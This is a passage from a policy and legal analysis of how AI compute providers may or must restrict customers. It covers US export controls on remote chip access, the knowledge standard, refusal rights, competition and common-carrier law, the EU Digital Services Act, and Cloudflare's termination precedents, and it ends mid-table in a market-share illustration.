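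This distinction made overseas data centres valuable to Chinese AI developers. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, sold Chinese developers remote access to American chips. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access a feature of the earlier policy, not a loophole.

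### Training models for weapons or military intelligence

BIS narrowed providers' freedom to rent out compute in a policy statement of 13 May 2025, which explained how existing end-use controls could apply to training AI models (BIS, 2025). The statement created no new rule, and the controls remain in force. It concerns customers headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

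A licence may be necessary when a company knows that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and does any of the following:

- supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for those customers;
- puts chips that a provider already has to that use, which counts as an in-country transfer;
- as a "US person", gives support or performs a service that may assist the training.

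The last item matters most to an infrastructure provider because it applies even when no chip crosses a border. "US persons" include American companies, their foreign branches, and American citizens wherever they work. A US provider could therefore need a licence to help train a model for Chinese military intelligence on servers in Virginia. An American engineer employed by a data centre in Malaysia could need one for the same kind of work.

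The statement is less clear about how much a provider must know. The introduction to the list requires knowledge of the weapons or military-intelligence use, but the individual items refer only to knowledge that the training is for a customer from one of those countries. The better reading is that the provider must know both, since otherwise the statement would cover a Chinese retailer training a model to forecast shoe demand. But BIS also determined that access to advanced chips for training could enable military uses in those countries. The law firm Miller & Chevalier warns in its *Trade Compliance Flash* that the statement puts providers on notice and may allow BIS to impute knowledge to them in some cases.

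BIS may also add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models that could support such uses for these customers, even if the company has broken no rule. Listing would restrict the company's future purchases of American technology, which could be worse than a fine for a data-centre operator that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two.

### The rule on overseas data centres

On 19 November 2026, BIS put a broader restriction into force without waiting for new legislation. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), already binds companies while BIS collects comments and considers changes. Even where there is no military purpose, the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate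 parent, in a D:5 country or Macau.

The rule still regulates chips, not rental itself. If a data centre in Japan bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the centre's owner or operator, must get the licence, even if they took no part in the original export.

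"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS adopted in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s therefore reach the threshold.

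A provider cannot avoid the threshold by dividing an order between two connected sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. The firm describes the threshold as covering a data centre's service to "companies" from the listed countries, whereas Wiley refers to service to "an entity". Until BIS clarifies whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined, the cautious course is to add up the computing that all such customers use.

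BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social-media users. A provider therefore has to ask some customers what they will use the chips for to find out whether they need a licence. The exemption could be hard to enforce, because a customer can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model.

Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence to continue serving them. BIS will consider applications case by case. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important to industry.

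The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States. The requirement depends on where the chips are sent, not on who rents them, so a Singapore company that rents servers in Japan does not trigger it. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system it had never enforced.

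The new remote-access control does not cover data centres in the United States. It applies to in-country transfers, which happen only within a foreign country, so BIS cannot use it to require a licence for chips that never leave the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from US data centres. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accounts for most of this, with the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. The chip figure is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000, and some of the capacity may serve TikTok's American business rather than a Chinese AI laboratory.

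Rogelberg cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer sites in third countries to American ones because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

### Proposals that are not law

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over compute rental by letting it require licences and impose penalties for remote access to controlled items. BIS would still have to write rules on which customers and services need a licence. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

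Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, as McCormick's office (2025) announced in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*. The research group IAPS argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that this version, S. 3519, defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. After the House vote, the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Renting in US data centres remained legal in December. If the bill is not law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

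On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US cloud infrastructure providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would have to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment and contact details, identify its beneficial owners, and make sure that foreign resellers do the same. They would also have to report when foreign customers train large models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule, so these duties are not in force.

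The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump issued the first, on malicious cyber activity, in January 2021. President Biden issued the second, on AI, in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The department could still try to finalise the identity checks under the first order, but the reporting duty has lost much of its basis.

Congress has also considered a gentler bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it on 26 June 2026 (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Voluntary reporting would do little to find customers whom a provider has never tried to identify.

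Some providers already have to verify customers as a condition of receiving chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, a company in China can get case-by-case consideration for certain chips if it checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. This condition applies only to recipients who seek those licences, not to the cloud industry in general.

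### What a provider "knows", and when it must ask

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. In BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, part of the regulations in force, it covers both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will occur. Regulators can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, the standard has been in the regulations since 1996, and a similar one applies to foreign bribery.

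BIS has recently begun to use the full definition in its cases. On 28 July 2025, the government announced a $140 million resolution with the chip-design software company Cadence over exports to China. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, notes that the BIS settlement depended on what the exporter had "reason to know" and not only on what it knew. A provider that sees several signs that a customer is military therefore cannot rely on the fact that the customer never admitted it.

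A provider does not have to investigate every customer's purpose. The customer guidance attached to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* generally lets a company rely on what its customer tells it, unless there is a warning sign or a specific rule requires more. The November rule goes further and requires data centres to check whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

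Warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, create a duty to ask. A familiar example is a buyer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added signs specific to AI hardware. Examples in Crowell & Moring's summary of the guidance include a buyer who provides no final installation address and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure for the chips.

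The guidance also recommends extra review of data centres with more than 10 megawatts of suitable capacity, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. That figure is now too high to screen remote access well, because the roughly 760 H100s that reach the November rule's threshold need only about one megawatt.

Many of these signs apply more to companies that sell chips than to those that rent them out. For a rental, the equivalents might be a reseller that will not name its customer, payment from an unrelated company, or a newly formed firm that orders far more capacity than its business could use. If a provider cannot resolve its concern, BIS advises it to decline the transaction or apply for a licence.

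A provider is not allowed to "self-blind", which means avoiding information in order not to know it. CoreWeave's promise not to examine OpenAI's data is probably compatible with this rule, because OpenAI is a well-known American company and the contract has an exception for legal requirements. The same promise to an anonymous customer would look much more like deliberate avoidance.

A provider that knows a violation has occurred or is about to occur may not proceed with the transaction. Hughes Hubbard points out in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* that the prohibition also affects financing. A lender to a data centre therefore has reason to care who rents it. Penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction, which could be billions of dollars for a long reservation of chips.

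This partly resolves the difficulty in CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, which permits suspension only on listed grounds. Under general principles of US contract law, a court will not ordinarily make a company do something a statute forbids, and a legal prohibition can excuse a failure to perform. But the provider would have to prove that the supply was unlawful. If it suspended service on a suspicion that proved wrong, it could owe damages for the interruption.

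### The freedom to refuse

Outside these rules, US law generally lets a provider choose its customers and the uses it will support. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised a seller's right to decide independently whom to deal with, provided the seller does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. A cloud company may refuse to host autonomous weapons or gambling software without proving that either is harmful.

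Some reasons for refusing a customer are illegal. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 still forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. A provider may ask where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, but it may not reject an American start-up because its founder has Chinese ancestry. The Anti-Boycott Act of 2018 prohibits US companies from joining foreign boycotts of countries friendly to the United States. If a government fund offered to buy capacity on condition that no Israeli company used the same site, a US provider generally could not agree.

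A provider must also follow the contracts it has signed. AWS suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 over posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that AWS owed it 30 days' notice and had conspired with Twitter to remove a competitor. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, because the contract appeared to allow immediate suspension for a breach and Parler had offered very little evidence of a conspiracy. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a clear suspension clause will usually protect a provider.

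In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a standard term that entitles a provider to supply no service at all to be reasonable if the provider is to rely on it. A vague ban on anything "harmful to others" would be harder to defend as reasonable than a ban on developing biological weapons.

### When the provider is dominant or a competitor

Competition law can apply when a restriction protects the provider's own business. For example, a cloud company that makes its own language model might forbid customers to train competing models, or cut off a rival developer for a minor policy violation. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 would require the rival to show that the provider had monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of obtaining it, and used the restriction to exclude competition.

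This would be difficult against any of today's cloud companies. US courts rarely find monopoly power at a market share below 50%, and even Amazon has only about half that. The rival might argue for a narrower market, such as large clusters of advanced chips available this year, in which a single supplier could have a much larger share. Even if a court accepted that market, the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* says that companies with monopoly power generally need not help their competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* in 1985, where a company ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival and seemed willing to lose money to harm it. A provider that abruptly cuts off a paying AI developer and leaves the chips idle would come closest to that case.

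European law is somewhat stricter. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids abuse of a dominant position, and a company with a 50% market share is normally presumed dominant. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a refusal to supply was usually an abuse only if the service was indispensable to the rival. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in a case about Google's Android Auto that the service need not be indispensable if a dominant company built its platform for others to use. A rented cloud seems to fit that description better than the private newspaper-delivery network in *Bronner*. The provider could still defend a restriction that had a genuine safety purpose and went no further than necessary.

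The UK Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had significant market power in cloud services. It was mainly concerned with the difficulty of switching providers and with Microsoft's software licences, but the finding would help a customer show that either company was dominant. In November 2025, the European Commission opened investigations into whether to designate the same companies' cloud services as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. This rule would limit how a provider could use information it gathered while looking for misuse.

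An agreement between providers is legally riskier than a policy that each adopts alone. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft jointly refused to serve developers of face-recognition systems, the developers could challenge this as a group boycott under section 1 of the Sherman Act or as an anti-competitive agreement under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Neither provision requires any of the companies to be dominant. The companies may lawfully adopt the same policy independently.

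European competition guidelines from July 2023 leave some room for joint standards. Under them, Article 101 does not apply to agreements whose only aim is to comply with sufficiently precise prohibitions in binding international treaties. A joint ban on helping to make biological weapons could plausibly qualify, because a treaty has outlawed them since 1975, but a joint ban on lawful surveillance would not.

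### Common carriers

Common carriers, such as railways and traditional telephone companies, must serve the public without unreasonable discrimination. If cloud providers had this status, they could still refuse illegal uses but would have much less freedom to refuse lawful ones. No US federal law currently treats them as common carriers.

The Communications Act imposes common-carrier duties on telecommunications services but not on information services. Its definition of an information service includes the capability to store, process and retrieve information through telecommunications, which describes a cloud fairly well. In January 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that even broadband internet access is an information service, so the argument for regulating clouds as telecommunications is now very weak.

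Courts can also ask whether a company offers its service to everyone on the same general terms. In a 1976 communications regulation case, the appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to serve a customer and on what terms. CoreWeave's very different contracts with Meta and OpenAI are good evidence that it decides case by case. Its click-through service for small customers looks more like a general offer to the public, but that alone does not create a legal duty to serve them.

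Congress or a state could try to create such a duty. Social-media companies have resisted similar laws by arguing that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech, and the Supreme Court largely accepted that reasoning in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. A bare-metal provider would have a weaker claim because it does not arrange or display its customers' work, and few people would see renting a server to a developer as an endorsement of the developer's model. Legislators might therefore find it easier to require open access to computing than to a social network.

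### Article 14 of the EU Digital Services Act

The EU regulates how a provider states and enforces restrictions but leaves it considerable freedom over what to restrict. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act has applied to hosting services generally since 17 February 2024, and the Act's introductory text gives cloud computing as an example of hosting. The article also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to customers in the EU.

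Under Article 14, a provider's terms must explain any restrictions on the information that customers supply and how the provider enforces them, including through automated decisions and human review. The terms must be clear, unambiguous and publicly available. The provider must also inform customers of significant changes. CoreWeave's policy of posting a new version online and leaving customers to find it would probably not meet this requirement for its European customers.

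The article also requires providers to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they apply restrictions, and to consider everyone's rights and legitimate interests. If one user of a medical chatbot generates illegal images and the developer can promptly block that user, it would be hard to justify shutting down the whole cluster and cutting off thousands of patients. Article 17 requires a hosting company to give reasons when it suspends or ends service because a customer's information is illegal or violates its terms.

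It is unclear how far these duties cover restrictions on AI development. They concern "information provided by" customers, which probably includes training data and stored models. But a ban on using rented servers to design missiles restricts the purpose for which customers use the service, so a provider could argue that Article 14 covers the ban only when the provider enforces it against particular files or outputs.

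The Act defines terms and conditions broadly enough to include any clause governing the relationship between provider and customer. Read literally, Article 14 would therefore require a provider to publish even individually negotiated restrictions on stored information, although large compute contracts are usually secret. The drafters were probably thinking of standard terms, but a provider could reduce the risk of a breach by publishing its content restrictions and keeping only the commercial terms confidential. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

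### An order for 5,000 chips

Suppose a company registered in Japan orders a year's use of 5,000 H100s from a US provider through a reseller. The company is a subsidiary of a foreign group, and nobody has said what it will do with the chips.

The provider must find out who the reseller's customer is and who owns it. Sanctions law makes this necessary in practice wherever the servers are. If they are outside the United States, the November rule also requires the provider to find out where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule applies because 5,000 H100s come to about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold, and because it covers indirect access through a reseller.

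The provider does not always have to ask what the chips are for. If the customer's parent company is a Japanese carmaker and nothing seems suspicious, US export law lets the provider accept the order without knowing whether the chips will be used to design engines or answer customers' questions. If the parent is Chinese and the servers are overseas, the provider must either obtain a licence or learn enough to establish that the recommender exemption applies. A customer's refusal to explain its purpose is a warning sign that the provider must resolve, wherever the servers are.

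| What the provider learns | Servers in the United States | Servers abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked persons own at least half of the customer | Refuse, unless OFAC permits the service | Refuse, unless OFAC permits the service |
| The parent is in China; the purpose is an ordinary commercial language model | May accept | Refuse without a BIS licence |
| The parent is in China; the purpose is a commercial recommender system | May accept | May accept under the exemption |
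| The model will serve Chinese military intelligence | Refuse without a BIS licence | Refuse without a BIS licence |
| The parent is in Japan; there are no warning signs | May accept | May accept |

The provider may ask for more than the law requires, such as a description of the model, its intended users and any safety tests. The customer can refuse and go to another provider. If the provider develops competing models, it would be wise to ask only for what it needs and keep the answers from its AI team. The provider may also reject a lawful project under its own policy, subject to the limits described above.

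The answers can become outdated during the year. If a Chinese group bought the Japanese company six months into a rental of overseas servers, the provider would need a licence to continue serving it because it would now have a Chinese parent, even if the engineers, program and chips stayed the same.

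## Whether a provider should restrict uses

Within the rules on sanctions, export controls, discrimination and competition, a provider can largely decide which uses of AI to support. It may restrict a use to prevent harm, expecting that the customer can do less damage without the hardware. Or it may not want to take part in a use it objects to, even if it knows another provider will supply the customer. A restriction that prevents no harm can still achieve the second aim, so whether it succeeds depends on the provider's reason for imposing it.

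### What a provider can do that others cannot

Developers build AI systems from chips, data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever holds a chip can stop anyone else from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it, and that two customers cannot use the same processing time. But anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free once they are public. For example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

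Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer turned away by one of them loses access to a much larger share of the market than a website dropped by one of thousands of web hosts.

Providers have less control over the use of finished models than over training. Sastry and colleagues concede that it is very hard to find every copy of a model, because a single copy can run on relatively little hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made control through large clouds partly obsolete. The reply is that the companies that rent out training clusters also run finished models for customers, and could check identities and keep records for both services.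 This works for a service with millions of users, which needs a large data centre, but not for a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a few of his own machines.

The model developer is normally better placed than the provider to stop misuse, so the provider matters most when the developer is the wrongdoer. A developer might train a model to write ransomware, or run a dangerous model internally without releasing it. There may then be no outside users to complain and no application company to step in, so the provider may be the only other business able to stop the work.

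Ball (2025) makes a related argument about AI developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks most rules about AI uses should punish harm after it happens, because preventive rules burden businesses throughout the economy with paperwork. He makes an exception for harm on a scale that the police cannot handle. If AI agents could commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, he argues, it would be unjust to leave the whole problem to the police and ask little of the developer. Ball does not extend this argument to compute providers, but a defender of provider restrictions can do so when the developer refuses to act.

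An outside provider cannot lock a developer out of servers the developer owns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google and Meta, which both develop leading models, together own about a third of the world's AI computing power.

There is also a moral argument, which does not depend on how much harm a refusal would prevent. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should take care not to infringe people's rights and remedy the harm they cause, even where no statute requires it. A provider that knows a customer is using its servers to track dissidents can't fully answer a complaint by pointing out that local law allows the tracking. But cutting off a customer can also damage people's rights if patients or journalists rely on the same service. The principles therefore give the provider a reason to investigate and weigh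 the harms, but they don't by themselves justify a ban.

### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues make the most detailed case for giving compute providers a public role, and they propose a four-part scheme for it. They compare providers with airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

As securers, providers protect models, training data and other secrets from theft. They guard the buildings, keep the hardware's built-in software up to date and run firewalls, while customers look after the software they install. According to the paper, current measures can stop opportunistic thieves if customers also invest in security, but they can't stop well-funded, persistent experts.

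Providers keep records of who used how much computing. After an accident, investigators could use these records to find out which company had trained or run the system. In many cases the provider would keep the records private until a law or warrant required it to hand them over.

A verifier also checks what customers tell it. Suppose the government must be told about any training run above a certain size, and a developer says it used its chips to train several small models. The provider would compare that account with the pattern of use on its machines. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks, comparable to tax audits, for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work.

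Enforcers withhold computing from customers who break the rules. A provider could close the customer's account, stop one job, reduce the number of chips, slow access or impose a fine. The paper argues for keeping enforcement separate from verification. A provider might cut off a customer because of information from the police, or it might find a violation itself and leave the response to a regulator.

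Most of this requires no list of forbidden uses. A provider could carry out all four roles without taking a position on face recognition or political advertising. In the paper's examples, a developer lacks a licence, fails to report a large training run or deploys a model that spreads like a computer worm. The paper limits the scheme to the few companies at the frontier of AI, and describes it as better suited to risks from large-scale training and deployment than to AI risks in general.

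In one passage, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add terms on AI development and use to their own terms of service, and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. This supports a provider's freedom to write use restrictions, but in that passage they do not specify which uses to restrict or explain why a company should make that choice.

They consider it easy for a provider to close an account, but currently impossible to cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. This assessment also makes narrow bans less attractive, because a provider that wanted to stop one use would often have to close the customer's account.

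Heim and colleagues want providers to be supervised if they police AI, and propose inspecting and perhaps licensing them. When a provider and a developer are the same firm or close partners, both gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest whistleblower schemes and possibly limits on such partnerships. They describe their paper as a conceptual model and leave open whether providers should accept these roles at all, so the paper is not enough on its own to justify a provider's private list of banned uses.

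### What providers have asked for

Microsoft asked for some of these duties before that paper appeared. Its president, Brad Smith, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023, building on a company blueprint from that May. His testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), proposed a scheme called "KY3C", for "know your customer, cloud, and content".

The customer part might require a cloud company hosting a highly capable model to know who was accessing it, at least for high-risk or sensitive uses. That could include the users of a customer's model as well as the customer itself. The cloud part would require developers of such models to use government-licensed infrastructure. The content part would let the public tell when AI had made or altered an image or video.

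Smith also wanted a licence for infrastructure running AI that controls critical systems such as the power grid. He compared this to the brake that catches a lift when its cable breaks, because the operator of the machines could still intervene if controls in the application failed.

Smith's proposal would legally require checks on some sensitive uses. Congress and regulators would decide which systems and customers it covered, so the cloud company would not need to set rules for society. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because a large company can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than a new competitor can. Heim and colleagues warn that such requirements could strengthen the largest cloud companies.

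Microsoft became more cautious when the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that the company asked the department on 29 April to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements". Microsoft may not have changed its mind, since Smith had spoken mostly of highly capable models and sensitive uses, while the department wanted information on foreign customers renting any kind of infrastructure.

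Know-your-customer proposals also differ on whether providers should ask about purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose among the facts to verify, though an intention is harder to check than a name. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) records an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, that such checks conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues reply that their checks would apply to a few large companies, and that privacy law protects companies' information less strictly than individuals'.

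In May 2026, after his company SpaceX had agreed to rent computing to Anthropic, a rival of its own AI business, Elon Musk explained that nobody he met there had "set off my evil detector", as Dastin and Soni report. He offered capacity to other AI companies that made similar efforts for humanity. According to Fortune (2026), he also wrote that SpaceX could take the computing back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Musk, not a regulator, set that standard, and a customer would struggle to predict how he would apply it.

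### Cloudflare's three exceptions

Companies that keep websites running argued about this kind of discretion long before AI developers began renting data centres. Some of the best evidence comes from Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and protects them from denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a site with traffic until it stops working. Cloudflare says it should not use this protection to judge what people publish, but it has done so three times.

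The first was on 16 August 2017, when Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that GoDaddy and Google had already refused to host. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the tipping point was when the site's team claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. Cloudflare's terms let the company end service at its sole discretion. Prince was blunter in an email to his staff, saying that he had woken up in a bad mood and made the decision, and that "No one should have that power", according to Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*.

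In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Prince explained why he called his own decision dangerous. He listed the businesses that help bring a page to a reader, from the platform and the web host to the browser maker. Any of them could police content, and there was no agreement on which should. If a website needed one of a few giant networks to survive, the companies running those networks would largely determine what could be online.

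Prince thought due process was a better guide than free speech because more countries accept it. Under due process, people should be able to know the rules in advance, and decisions should be public and not arbitrary. In his view, companies lacked the legitimacy that courts, legislators and law enforcement had to restrict content.

Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The man suspected of murdering 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, appeared to have posted a statement there just before the attack. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince accepted that the forum might not have broken the letter of the law, but called it "lawless by design" and linked it to several killings. He wrote that the decision had solved Cloudflare's own problem but not the Internet's. The Daily Stormer was by then boasting of more readers than ever, having quickly returned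 through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process.

By August 2022 Cloudflare had decided that it should not hold this power over its security services. Prince and Starzak explained in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that after both terminations, authoritarian governments tried far more often to get it to drop human-rights organisations, often quoting Cloudflare's own justifications back to it.

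Within days, Cloudflare made another exception and blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users were harassing people, after threats on the site escalated over 48 hours. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince cited an "immediate threat to human life" and said that the police were investigating too slowly to counter it. He now thought that waiting for legal process would have been right in the two earlier cases. He complained that infrastructure companies had no way to work quickly with legal authorities in an emergency. He also admitted that the block might make the site's users more dangerous.

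Critics dispute Cloudflare's claim to be neutral. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious networks, found that sites selling hosting to criminals were using Cloudflare's servers. The Counter Extremism Project's *Don't Call Us Nazis, We Just Take Their Money* calls the company's commitment to free speech a spurious excuse and notes that it dropped the Daily Stormer without identifying a clear breach of policy. The criticism about the Daily Stormer is hard to answer, because written rules would have let Cloudflare refuse such a site without relying on Prince's mood, and would have given other customers some protection from that mood.

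### How far Cloudflare's reasons apply to rented chips

Cloudflare's most distinctive argument against withdrawing service does not apply to compute providers. When Cloudflare withdraws security protection from a website, the site goes offline only if somebody attacks it, which is usually a crime. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to stop protecting the Daily Stormer so that they could attack it. A compute provider that ends a rental withdraws its own hardware and does not depend on vigilantes to stop the customer.

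Renting out servers is closer to web hosting, which Cloudflare treats differently. Prince and Starzak accept an obligation to restrict content that Cloudflare itself hosts, including malware, fraud and material that incites violence. A developer's model and data likewise sit on the compute provider's machines, and the model usually stops working when the provider turns those machines off. By Cloudflare's reasoning, a compute provider has more responsibility than a telephone company or a service that protects against attacks.

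Starzak argues in *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* that a complaint should go to whoever can act most precisely, and that a complaint about one image should not bring down a whole website. A web host can often remove one page, but if criminals use a chatbot to defraud pensioners, a bare-metal provider would have to cut off the chatbot's honest users too. Starzak's principle therefore favours sending the complaint to the model developer, which can block only the criminals.

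A provider can reduce this damage by asking the developer to act first, then limiting the service if the developer refuses. In Starzak's similar account of Cloudflare's three exceptions, the sites had inspired physical harm, and neither the police nor the companies able to take more targeted action had dealt with it. An infrastructure company would then intervene only as a last resort, which is a defensible rule for AI as well. But a provider that seldom sees what the model produces may not know that the developer has failed.

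Prince's doubts about legitimacy apply fairly strongly to compute providers. Their engineers understand cooling and networks but may know little about policing or epidemics. A provider can hire experts, but they can't settle whether a city should use face recognition, because informed people disagree about the values involved as well as the facts. Providers need less judgement to ban something that legislatures or treaties already condemn. Putting the rule in the contract also meets part of Prince's test of due process, because the customer can read it before signing.

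Pressure from governments is a more serious worry than clumsiness. Once a provider has shown that it will cut off one lawful customer for moral reasons, others will ask it to cut off customers they object to. Ball predicts that groups whose interests AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, would lobby a central AI regulator for rules that slow AI down. The largest cloud providers could become similar targets. A company with data centres in many countries is easier to threaten than a legislature, because each government can threaten the buildings on its territory.

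Starzak reports that Cloudflare has received complaints apparently meant to intimidate journalists or disrupt competitors. An AI company's compute provider may itself be a competitor. Some of Anthropic's suppliers develop rival models and would gain if they found a reason to slow Anthropic down. Suppliers may also be too lenient, because they earn rent from Anthropic and some own shares in it. An independent reviewer would help with both problems, as would a rule separating the staff who investigate misuse from the staff who build the provider's own models.

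### Electricity, telephones, banks and landlords

People on both sides argue by comparing compute providers with suppliers in older industries, and the comparisons mostly depend on what a supplier knows and whether the customer can go elsewhere.

An electricity company supplies toy factories and cigarette factories alike. In many places the law requires it to serve everyone who pays the standard rate and, in return, protects its local monopoly. Compute providers have no such duty or monopoly, and they negotiate with large customers individually. They would be more like electricity companies if a few of them came to control nearly all AI computing. Supporters of restrictions welcome concentration because it makes a refusal effective, but it also makes the refusal harder to justify because the customer can't buy computing elsewhere.

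Prince and Starzak prefer the analogy of a telephone company, which doesn't cut off a caller for saying something racist. The analogy is persuasive for speech, but a developer training a model to find weaknesses in hospital computers is making a tool, and few people would defend that as free speech. In the United States, even telephone companies must block some illegal automated calls, though the rules define the abuse for them.

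Smith's example is banks, which identify customers, look for suspicious payments and report them to the authorities. Heim and colleagues add that banks far outnumber the companies able to supply computing for frontier AI. But a bank can see who paid whom and how much, while a bare-metal provider sees mainly how hard its chips are working. Banks also look for crimes that legislators have defined, so the comparison supports identity checks and reports to the police much better than it supports a ban on lawful uses. Banks that refuse lawful customers face strong political opposition, and in August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against the practice.

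A commercial landlord is the best comparison for a provider whose customer reserves a data centre for years, though it fits small on-demand customers poorly. A lease can limit a shop to selling books, and the tenant knows this before signing. No one expects the landlord to tolerate a drugs laboratory on the premises. But a landlord often has to go to court to remove a tenant, while a provider can end access in seconds. Together, these points are a reason to let providers restrict uses by contract while giving customers notice and a chance to object before access ends.

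### Illustration: a ban across 70% of the market

A customer that one provider refuses may go to another. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing. Suppliers with 70 units ban a lawful use, such as mass face recognition, and suppliers with the other 30 allow it. A customer that needs 5 units for that use may still get them from the suppliers that allow it.

These numbers are invented but not outlandish. Epoch AI puts the five largest owners' share at 71%, although that includes chips they keep for themselves. It also estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100s were operating at the end of 2025. Five per cent of that is 800,000, which is more than xAI had and probably less than Anthropic had.

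The result depends on how much of the remaining 30 units is free.

| Free units at suppliers without the ban | Units the customer gets | Immediate effect |
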